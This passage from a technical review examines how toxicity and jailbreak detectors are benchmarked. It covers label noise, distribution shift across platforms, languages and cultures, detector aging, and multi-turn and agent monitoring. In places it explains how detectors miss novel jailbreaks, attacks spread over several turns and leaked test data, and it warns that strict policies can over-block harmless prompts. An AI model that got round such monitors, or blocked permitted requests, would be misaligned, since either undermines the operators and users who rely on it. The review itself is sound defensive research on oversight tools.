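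The calculation probably exaggerates the effect of a given number of errors. Real errors are more common on borderline prompts, which even a good detector might rank near the boundary between toxic and benign. Mislabelling these prompts has less effect than mislabelling prompts ranked at the very top or bottom.

Small differences between detectors are still unsafe to interpret. In the comparison by Lek and colleagues, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard scored 0.905 on ToxicChat and the 8-billion version 0.898. If their test contained 362 toxic prompts, one harmless prompt mislabeled as toxic and ranked last by a detector would lower that detector's AUPRC by about 0.0025. Three such errors could account for the whole gap. But both models are scored against the same labels, so an error changes the gap only if they rank the mislabeled prompt differently. Large gaps, such as 0.905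 for Qwen3Guard versus 0.579 for Llama Guard 3, are very unlikely to come from scattered errors.

Wrong labels affect recall at a low false positive rate even more. At a rate of 0.1%, MULI can make about five false alarms on ToxicChat, and three of these are the requests for naughty lines, the OnlyFans tweet and something risqué. Relabelling those three as toxic would raise its recall at this rate above the published 42.5%.

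### Relabelling and extra annotators

Relabelling is the obvious way to fix accidental labelling errors. In a case study on Jigsaw's comments, Zhu and colleagues found that their software reduced the human work needed to find a given number of missed toxic comments by about 90%. Language models trained on the corrected data also performed better. These results are good evidence for cleaning training data, where a few mistaken corrections do little harm.

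Test data need more care, because the choice of prompts to check can favour one detector. If reviewers read only the prompts on which detector A disagrees with the labels, they will correct wrong labels that count against A but miss those that count against only B. A fairer audit would combine disagreements from several detectors with a random sample, and hide the original labels from the reviewers. To compare just two detectors, reviewers could save work by rereading only the prompts that the two rank very differently. Scores from before and after a label change are not comparable, so the benchmark's makers should keep every version available.

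Having several annotators label each prompt independently reduces accidental labeling errors without having to guess which labels are wrong. If each annotator misses 10% of toxic prompts and the misses are independent, a majority vote of three misses 2.8% and a majority vote of five misses 0.9%. The gains would be smaller in practice because annotators tend to find the same prompts hard, so their misses are rarely independent.

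To test how many ratings a comment needs, Kumar and colleagues collected ten ratings for each of 200 comments and measured how many it took for the running average to come within 10% of the final average. Two ratings were enough for 37% of comments and five for 78%, with little improvement after that. By this standard, ToxicChat's two readers per prompt are few for contested prompts, although trained researchers following the same rules should need fewer ratings to agree than members of the public.

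Privacy is a harder problem than cost when collecting many judgments per prompt. Zhu and colleagues report that Jigsaw paid 1.5 cents per judgment, and estimate that ten judgments in each of seven categories for its two million comments would cost about $2 million. At the same price, ten judgments for each of ToxicChat's 10,166 prompts would cost about $1,500. Longer prompts and expert annotators would raise the price. Privacy concerns kept ToxicChat's makers from hiring crowd workers.

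### Soft labels and written policies

Adding annotators does not remove real disagreement, and a majority vote hides it. A soft label records the share of annotators who called a prompt toxic, such as 0.5 for an even split. A tester can repeatedly draw yes-or-no labels at random, in proportion to the votes, and calculate average precision (AP) each time. If half the annotators considered the prompt at rank 2 toxic, AP would be 0.681 in about half the draws and 0.875 in the rest. The tester could then see whether one detector beats another in nearly all draws or only in some.

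An even split among annotators can mean that everyone was unsure or that two groups firmly disagreed. A single soft label cannot distinguish these cases, which is a good reason to record votes by group, as DICES does. Even with soft labels, the operator must still decide whether the chatbot should answer a prompt.

Kumar and colleagues suggest setting a different threshold for each user. In their tests, this improved accuracy by 86% on average, compared with 22% for thresholds set by demographic group. Personal thresholds suit a filter that hides comments readers would rather not see, but they are poorly suited to many toxic prompts, because a request for a weapon or a threatening letter usually harms someone other than the user. They could still work for swearing or sexual content between adults, where the operator has little reason to impose one standard.

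Written policies are the best remedy for vague rules. An operator that wants to allow flirtation and block drug recipes can write that down, so annotators don't have to guess whether "something risque" counts. Suleymanov and colleagues had three annotators label chatbot replies under the MLCommons policy, and the annotators' kappa was 0.786. This is higher than the 0.55 for the hard WildGuardMix prompts, but the difference could be due to either the policy or easier items.

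Following a policy makes labels more consistent, but it does not show which policy is right. When Suleymanov and colleagues added OpenAI's usage rules to the MLCommons policy, one version of their system became 4.7 percentage points more accurate on a jailbreak benchmark, so its verdicts depended on which documents it could consult. Suleymanov and colleagues also warn that strictly applying a badly written policy could lead to automated over-censorship. Annotators who carefully followed such a policy would almost always agree, and a detector that matched their labels would score very well while blocking harmless prompts.

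## When the test data differ from real traffic

A benchmark contains prompts from particular people at a particular time, but operators use its scores to predict how a detector will perform on prompts from other people, usually years later. Researchers use the term *distribution shift* for a difference between the data used to train or test a detector and the data it processes in use. In the measured cases, the loss of performance ranges from a few points to nearly all of a detector's usefulness.

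### Prevalence, prompts and rules

Sometimes only the prevalence of toxic inputs changes. Recall and the false positive rate then stay the same, so an operator who knows the new prevalence can calculate the new precision.

The kind of prompt can also change, since users may write in another language, send longer messages or use new jailbreak texts. No formula predicts how these changes will affect recall and the false positive rate, so the tester needs labelled examples of the new prompts to measure them.

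What counts as toxic can also change while the prompts stay the same. Chu and colleagues point out that prompts about same-sex marriage may need different labels in Singapore and Taiwan, although people in both places speak Mandarin. Suleymanov and colleagues found a similar problem when they audited ToxicChat under policies written for chatbot replies. Some conversations had no reply and counted as safe whatever the user had asked for, because an empty reply cannot help anyone do harm. Suleymanov and colleagues attribute the labels reversed in their audit mostly to this kind of mismatch and to noisy data, rather than to isolated mistakes by annotators.

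A tester can separate the effects by relabelling some of the old prompts under the new rules, then comparing recall and the false positive rate on those prompts and the new ones. Most of the studies below did not do this, so their results usually mix two or three kinds of change.

### From social media to chatbots

When Lin and colleagues tested existing moderation tools on ToxicChat in 2023, OpenAI's service had a precision of 84.3% but a recall of 11.7%. It caught 10.5% of jailbreak prompts, and Perspective API caught 1.2%. These percentages are consistent with catching nine and one, respectively, of 86 jailbreak prompts in the test set.

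Commercial tools differ in their design, rules and thresholds as well as their training data. To isolate the effect of the data, Lin and colleagues trained the same small language model on one dataset at a time and tested each version on ToxicChat. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jailbreak recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw (online comments) | 57.1% | 19.0% | 28.4% | 4.7% |
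| ToxiGen (model-written statements about minorities) | 20.4% | 61.3% | 30.5% | 80.0% |
| RealToxicityPrompts (sentence openings from the web) | 36.9% | 67.5% | 47.7% | 37.7% |
| ConvAbuse (abuse aimed at conversational AI) | 59.5% | 46.7% | 51.6% | 32.3% |
| Six older datasets combined | 50.2% | 37.2% | 42.7% | 5.1% |
| ToxicChat | 75.9% | 68.7% | 72.1% | 83.5% |

ConvAbuse is the older dataset closest in form to ToxicChat, and training on it gave the best F1 of any older dataset, although the score varied a lot between runs (a standard deviation of 8 points). The model trained on all six older datasets did worse than the one trained on ConvAbuse alone, and it caught hardly any more jailbreak prompts than the one trained on Jigsaw comments.

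Except for the model trained on ToxiGen, every model that was trained on an older dataset and made any correct flags had lower recall for jailbreak prompts than for toxic prompts in general. The ToxiGen model caught 80% of jailbreak prompts, but it flagged three times as many prompts as there were toxic ones, and four in five of its flags were wrong. A detector that flags so much will catch many jailbreak prompts whether or not it recognises them.

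These results do not show how much of the loss came from differences in the text and how much from differences in the labelling rules. Jigsaw's labels concern rude comments, while ToxicChat's also cover harmful requests. Some of the loss may also come from the choice of threshold, since F1 is calculated at only one. The model trained on ToxicChat was tested on prompts from the same website and the same two weeks as its training data, labelled by the same four annotators, so it would probably score below 72.1% on another chatbot's traffic.

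### From public data to production traffic

Markov and colleagues measured a larger loss in 2022, when they tested models on traffic from OpenAI's live service (production). They first trained a model on about 90,000 public texts, then added 69,000 synthetic texts, and finally added 60,000 labelled texts from production. The table shows AUPRC for some categories, averaged over three runs.

| Category | Public data | With synthetic data | With production data as well |
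|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

For self-harm, AUPRC rose from 0.063 to 0.621, and nearly all of the gain came when production data was added. Synthetic data helped more with hate and worsened the result for graphic violence. Markov and colleagues did not report a model trained on public and production data without the synthetic texts, so the table can't show how much the synthetic texts still contributed once production data was included.

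The exact figures for rare harms may be unreliable because the test used only about 5,500 production texts, perhaps five of them about self-harm. But the gains are large in every category, including the common ones, so the general result does not depend on a few texts.

One cause was that models learned accidental features of their training data. An early version gave high hate scores to text containing the "#" symbol, probably because many of its hateful examples were short tweets. This might have improved its results on a test set of tweets, but it did not help with OpenAI's much longer texts.

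Markov and colleagues also tried to reduce the drop in performance without labelling production data. They gave the model 100,000 unlabelled production texts and trained it to represent public and production text in similar ways. When the labelled training data were all public, this raised AUPRC for self-harm from 0.063 to 0.281. Once the model had labelled production data, the technique added only 0.011 for self-harm and slightly lowered the score for hate. The technique is therefore only a partial substitute for labelled production data, and is useful mainly before an operator has any.

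### Between two chatbot datasets

Detectors can perform worse on a dataset they weren't trained on, even when it comes from the same website as their training data. Hu and colleagues trained one version of their detector, MULI, on ToxicChat and another on their labelled subset of LMSYS-Chat-1M, then tested each version on both datasets.

| Training data | AUPRC on ToxicChat | AUPRC on LMSYS-Chat-1M | Recall at 0.1% FPR on ToxicChat | Recall at 0.1% FPR on LMSYS-Chat-1M |
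|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.913 | 0.959 | 42.5% | 31.3% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 0.796 | 0.982 | 33.4% | 66.9% |

MULI's AUPRC on ToxicChat was 0.12 lower when it was trained on the other dataset instead of ToxicChat. It still beat OpenAI's service, which scored 0.631, but its lead shrank by about two fifths.

When MULI was trained on ToxicChat instead of LMSYS-Chat-1M, its AUPRC on LMSYS-Chat-1M fell by only 0.02, but its recall at a 0.1% false positive rate fell by more than half. A few benign prompts with very high scores can cause this, because they raise the threshold needed to stay at that rate while leaving most of the ranking intact. An operator who needs a very low false positive rate could therefore badly underestimate the loss in recall by looking only at AUPRC.

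The datasets also differ in difficulty. OpenAI's service scored 71.5% of the toxic prompts in the LMSYS-Chat-1M subset above 0.5, but only 14.9% of those in ToxicChat. The way Hu and colleagues built the subset could partly explain this difference. The subset is 26% toxic, so it is probably not a plain random sample of LMSYS-Chat-1M. That dataset comes with labels from OpenAI's service, and any selection based on them would have favoured prompts that are easy for the service to classify.

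Labelling differences may also explain some of MULI's loss. Different teams labelled ToxicChat and the subset, so when a detector is trained on one and tested on the other, both the prompts and the judgments about borderline cases differ.

### Across languages and cultures

Tasawong and colleagues built SEA-SafeguardBench to separate the effects of language and culture. It contains 21,640 prompts and replies in English and seven Southeast Asian languages, and every item has an English version. For the general part, they machine-translated 200 items from each of three English benchmarks and had fluent speakers correct the translations. For the "in-the-wild" part, native speakers wrote safe and unsafe prompts about 1,338 local topics, so these prompts do not come from chatbot logs, despite the name. The third part contains requests for content about local taboos, such as an article that encourages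 people to break one.

The table shows AUPRC on prompts for five of the detectors they tested.

| Detector | General, English | General, regional languages | Taboos, English | Taboos, regional languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.949 | 0.923 | 0.652 | 0.597 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.939 | 0.904 | 0.567 | 0.474 |
| Gemma-SEA-LION 27B | 0.909 | 0.885 | 0.654 | 0.647 |
| OpenAI's service | 0.880 | 0.783 | 0.455 | 0.403 |
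| PolyGuard 0.5B | 0.913 | 0.758 | 0.408 | 0.324 |

Moving from English to the regional languages lowered AUPRC (on a scale where 100 is perfect) by an average of 5.7 points on general prompts, 6.1 on prompts about local topics and 5.4 on taboo requests. The drop varied widely between models. On the general prompts, PolyGuard 0.5B lost 15.5 points and GPT-4o lost 2.6. Tamil and Burmese were the hardest languages.

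The detectors seemed to lack knowledge of which acts people in a country find unacceptable. They scored about 36 points lower on the taboo requests than on the general prompts, and the drop was almost the same in English as in the regional languages, so language was not the main obstacle. Local names and festivals were not the problem either, because most detectors scored above 0.90 on the English prompts about local topics.

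Some of the 36 points are due to prevalence. Tasawong and colleagues labelled disputed items "sensitive" and counted them as safe when testing prompts, and the taboo requests included more of these items than the general part did. Several detectors scored only about 0.30 on the taboo requests, so harmful prompts probably make up no more than about 30% of them, compared with half of the general part. A detector with 90% precision on an even mix would have 79% precision if 30% of prompts were harmful, which is a sizeable drop but well short of 36 points.

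The labeling rules also changed, because annotators of the taboo requests had to consider whether a text was appropriate under the traditions and regulations of the country concerned. Most guard models never learned to do this. Tasawong and colleagues instructed three general-purpose models to take local norms into account. For prompts in the regional languages, this raised the AUPRC of Gemma-SEA-LION, which had trained on many texts from the region, by 7.3 points, but slightly lowered the scores of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The instruction apparently helps only if a model has already learned the norms.

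### What local training achieved in Taiwan

Chu and colleagues trained Llama Guard 3 further on 16,267 Taiwanese prompts to make TWGuard. On 665 other prompts from the same collection, 133 of them unsafe, F1 rose from 67.6% to 96.5%, recall rose from 56.4% to 94.0%, and the false positive rate fell from 2.6% to 0.2% (one false alarm).

Other guard models made mistakes consistent with cultural differences. In strict mode, 18 of Qwen3Guard's 21 false alarms involved politics. One prompt asked the chatbot to speak as Taiwan's president and give a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine. Chu and colleagues consider this ordinary civic discussion in Taiwan, though it is sensitive in some other Mandarin-speaking places.

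But few of the unsafe prompts came directly from chatbot users. Of the 1,302 in the full collection, 48 were real messages to a Taiwanese chatbot and 621 were titles of posts on a popular forum. A language model wrote the other 633 by turning safe chatbot prompts into unsafe ones. If the test set has the same proportions, about five of its 133 unsafe prompts are real messages to a chatbot. About 69% of the unsafe prompts that Llama Guard missed used a mock-question format typical of Taiwanese internet culture. TWGuard's gain may therefore come partly from training on forum posts.

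The safe prompts were probably easy, because Chu and colleagues drew them from texts that automatic tools had scored as low in toxicity. The gain was smaller on ToxicChat, a truly independent test, where TWGuard had an F1 of 64.5%, compared with a published 53.8% for the original Llama Guard 3. This is still a good result for a model trained only on Taiwanese data, and it suggests that the model learned more than local slang.

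### How detectors and benchmarks age

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) examines how quickly a detector becomes outdated. Its dataset contains 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 benign ones, dated February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreak prompts at first and 5.5% nine months later.

Piet and colleagues then retrained the detector every week, treating its own earlier verdicts as correct labels. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the miss rate over the whole period fell from about 4% to 0.3%, as low as with human labels. They caution that this works only while jailbreaks change gradually. A completely new technique could escape the detector, enter the training data as benign and stay there.

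About 3,000 of the jailbreak prompts come from a simulation. For each day, Piet and colleagues drew ten texts at random from a website that collected jailbreaks, favouring those with many votes or a fast-growing number of votes, and added harmful requests to them. These prompts use only 76 different texts, so a text that a detector had already learned would appear again many times. Retraining may be less effective on real traffic, especially against people who deliberately write prompts to evade the detector, whom the study did not include.

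A benchmark ages differently from a detector because developers can study its jailbreak prompts for years. A current detector may therefore catch those prompts easily and still miss new ones. ToxicChat's prompts date from two weeks in the spring of 2023, before most of the period that Piet and colleagues studied. In 2026, Wu and colleagues still list it among the established tests for guard models.

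### Long conversations, files and agents

ToxicChat contains only opening messages, but people can spread a harmful request over several messages that each look acceptable alone. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) found that all three chatbots it tested gave much more harmful replies when a simulated user pursued a goal over several turns than when the user stated it in one message. *SafeMT* (2025), which tests conversations that include images, reports that the risk of a successful attack rises with the number of turns. Both studies show why detectors need to handle conversations, but they measure chatbots' replies rather than detectors' performance.

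According to *Conf-Guard* (2026), most classifiers handle one turn at a time and cannot use earlier messages. Some guard models, including Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, can read a whole conversation. But *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) notes that the developers of these models do not report measures designed for conversations, such as how long a model takes to detect an attack.

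The best direct evidence on multi-turn detection comes from *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026), which presents a detector that summarises each turn and then looks for patterns across turns. On 14,038 conversations, it had an F1 of 93.9%, 7 points above Claude Opus 4.7, with half the false positive rate. Detection over several turns is therefore feasible, but a score on single prompts cannot predict this result.

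A detector can score well on such tests without recognising harm. *Conf-Guard* uses harmful conversations produced partly by an automated attacker and benign ones from WildChat, so a detector could do well by recognising machine-written text. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* excludes another dataset from its main comparison because conversation length is a confounding factor. If harmful conversations are systematically longer than benign ones, a detector can score well by counting turns.

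False alarms also add up over a conversation. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of benign messages and its errors are independent, 18% of harmless 20-message conversations will contain at least one false alarm. A false positive rate measured on opening messages would not show how many conversations are affected.

Uploaded files create a related problem, because a harmful passage may be a tiny part of a long input. Hu and colleagues found that some of the toxic ToxicChat prompts that MULI missed were extremely long and contained only a little harmful content. A file can be much longer than any of these prompts, and ToxicChat can't be used to test detection in files.

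Agents, systems in which a language model takes a series of actions, differ even more from single prompts. For *BELLS*, Dorn, Variengien and colleagues (2024) recorded 200 runs of a simple agent playing text adventure games, with instructions to behave unethically in half of the runs. The records average about 92,500 words per run. Dorn and colleagues point out that an agent may make a promise at step 3 and break it at step 30, without the text of step 30 mentioning the promise. A detector that reads each step separately would miss this. A good score on single prompts may therefore not carry over to agents, though the study provides little evidence of how today's detectors perform, because it dates from 2024 and concerns the agent's conduct rather than a user's request.

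### Scores that rise without better detection

A developer can raise a ToxicChat score considerably by training on ToxicChat's own training half. MULI had an AUPRC of 0.769 after training on ten ToxicChat prompts, one of them toxic, and 0.913 after training on all 5,082. When Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard further on 20% of the same data, it did about as well as the general language model Llama 2 trained on all of it. The version of Llama Guard that Meta released had no such training, so its published AUPRC of 0.626 reflects performance on unfamiliar data.

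Training a detector on ToxicChat's training half is legitimate, and an operator with the same rules and users would benefit from it. But it is a mistake to compare that detector's results with those of one that was not trained on the data and so did not learn the annotators' habits.

Similar prompts in the training and test data can inflate scores further. Users in 2023 copied popular jailbreak texts from websites and forums, so ToxicChat's random split may well have put versions of the same text in both. Some of the 83.5% jailbreak recall in the experiment by Lin and colleagues could then come from memorizing particular texts. Hu and colleagues avoided this in their LMSYS-Chat-1M subset by grouping similar prompts and keeping each group on one side of the split.

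Leakage, in which test prompts or near copies of them end up in a detector's training data, is more serious. *GuardNet* (2026) describes a public detector with an F1 of 100% on a test that overlaps with public data, and an F1 of zero on 200 prompts it had not seen. *GuardNet* treats this as evidence of memorisation. But the zero may mostly reflect a difference in task, because the detector's makers designed it to catch attempts to override a system's instructions, and the 200 prompts are plain requests, half of them harmful.

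Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that all ten guard models tested were less accurate on newly written prompts than on public ones, by 6.5 to 57.2 percentage points. There were only 145 new prompts. They were also written to be subtle, so their difficulty and the leakage of public prompts into training data could both have contributed to the gap. A cleaner test would use new prompts of the same kind and difficulty as the public ones, so that leakage would be the likely reason if a detector did much worse on them.

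### Testing on an operator's own traffic

The most direct remedy is to label a new random sample of the operator's own prompts under the operator's own rules. This gives the prevalence and the false positive rate, and it shows which kinds of prompts the benchmarks omit. Estimating recall takes more labels because it depends only on the toxic prompts. If 1% of prompts are toxic, a sample of 10,000 contains about 100 toxic ones, enough to measure a recall of 80% to within about 8 percentage points.

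Even a few local labels can be useful for training. Trained on 50 prompts from ToxicChat, MULI had an AUPRC of 0.808 on ToxicChat's test half, slightly above the 0.796 it had after training on 6,535 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Labels also help an operator choose a threshold. Tasawong and colleagues found that ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B had their best F1 at thresholds of about 0.1, far below the usual 0.5.

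A test set with too many toxic prompts needs reweighting. If θ is the share of toxic prompts in the test and θ′ their share in real traffic, each toxic prompt gets a weight of θ′/θ and each benign prompt a weight of (1 − θ′)/(1 − θ). The tester then adds up weights instead of counting prompts. In the experiment by Markov and colleagues, 40.5% of the texts chosen by active learning were undesired, compared with 3.4% of random texts. Each undesired text would get a weight of 0.084 and each other text a weight of 1.62. A detector with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% would have a precision of 92% before reweighting and 36% after it.

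These weights correct only the prevalence. Active learning also picks harmless texts that a detector rates as suspicious, so the false positive rate measured on them will be higher than on ordinary traffic. Correcting this requires knowing each text's chance of selection and weighting the text accordingly, as Pinterest does.

Testers should also report results separately by source and language. Separate recall figures for TWGuard on chatbot messages, forum titles and model-written prompts would show whether its gain extends to what users type. Testers should disclose that the figure for chatbot messages would rest on about five unsafe examples. To measure how a detector ages, they should test it on prompts newer than those it was trained on. Piet and colleagues used each week's detector to judge the next week's prompts, which is much closer to real use than randomly splitting old and new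 prompts.

Outsiders can rarely test detectors on a large chatbot's traffic. Piet and colleagues call this the most accurate method but say privacy restrictions make it infeasible. A company can publish results from its own data, but Dorn and colleagues argue that in-house figures are not a solid basis for comparing products. They suggest that independent organisations keep some test sets private and regularly add new failures. Private test sets would reduce leakage, but readers would have to trust the testers' labels. A company could also let outside testers run several detectors on its traffic and publish only the totals, the prevalence of toxic messages and the labelling rules, so that users' messages never leave its systems.
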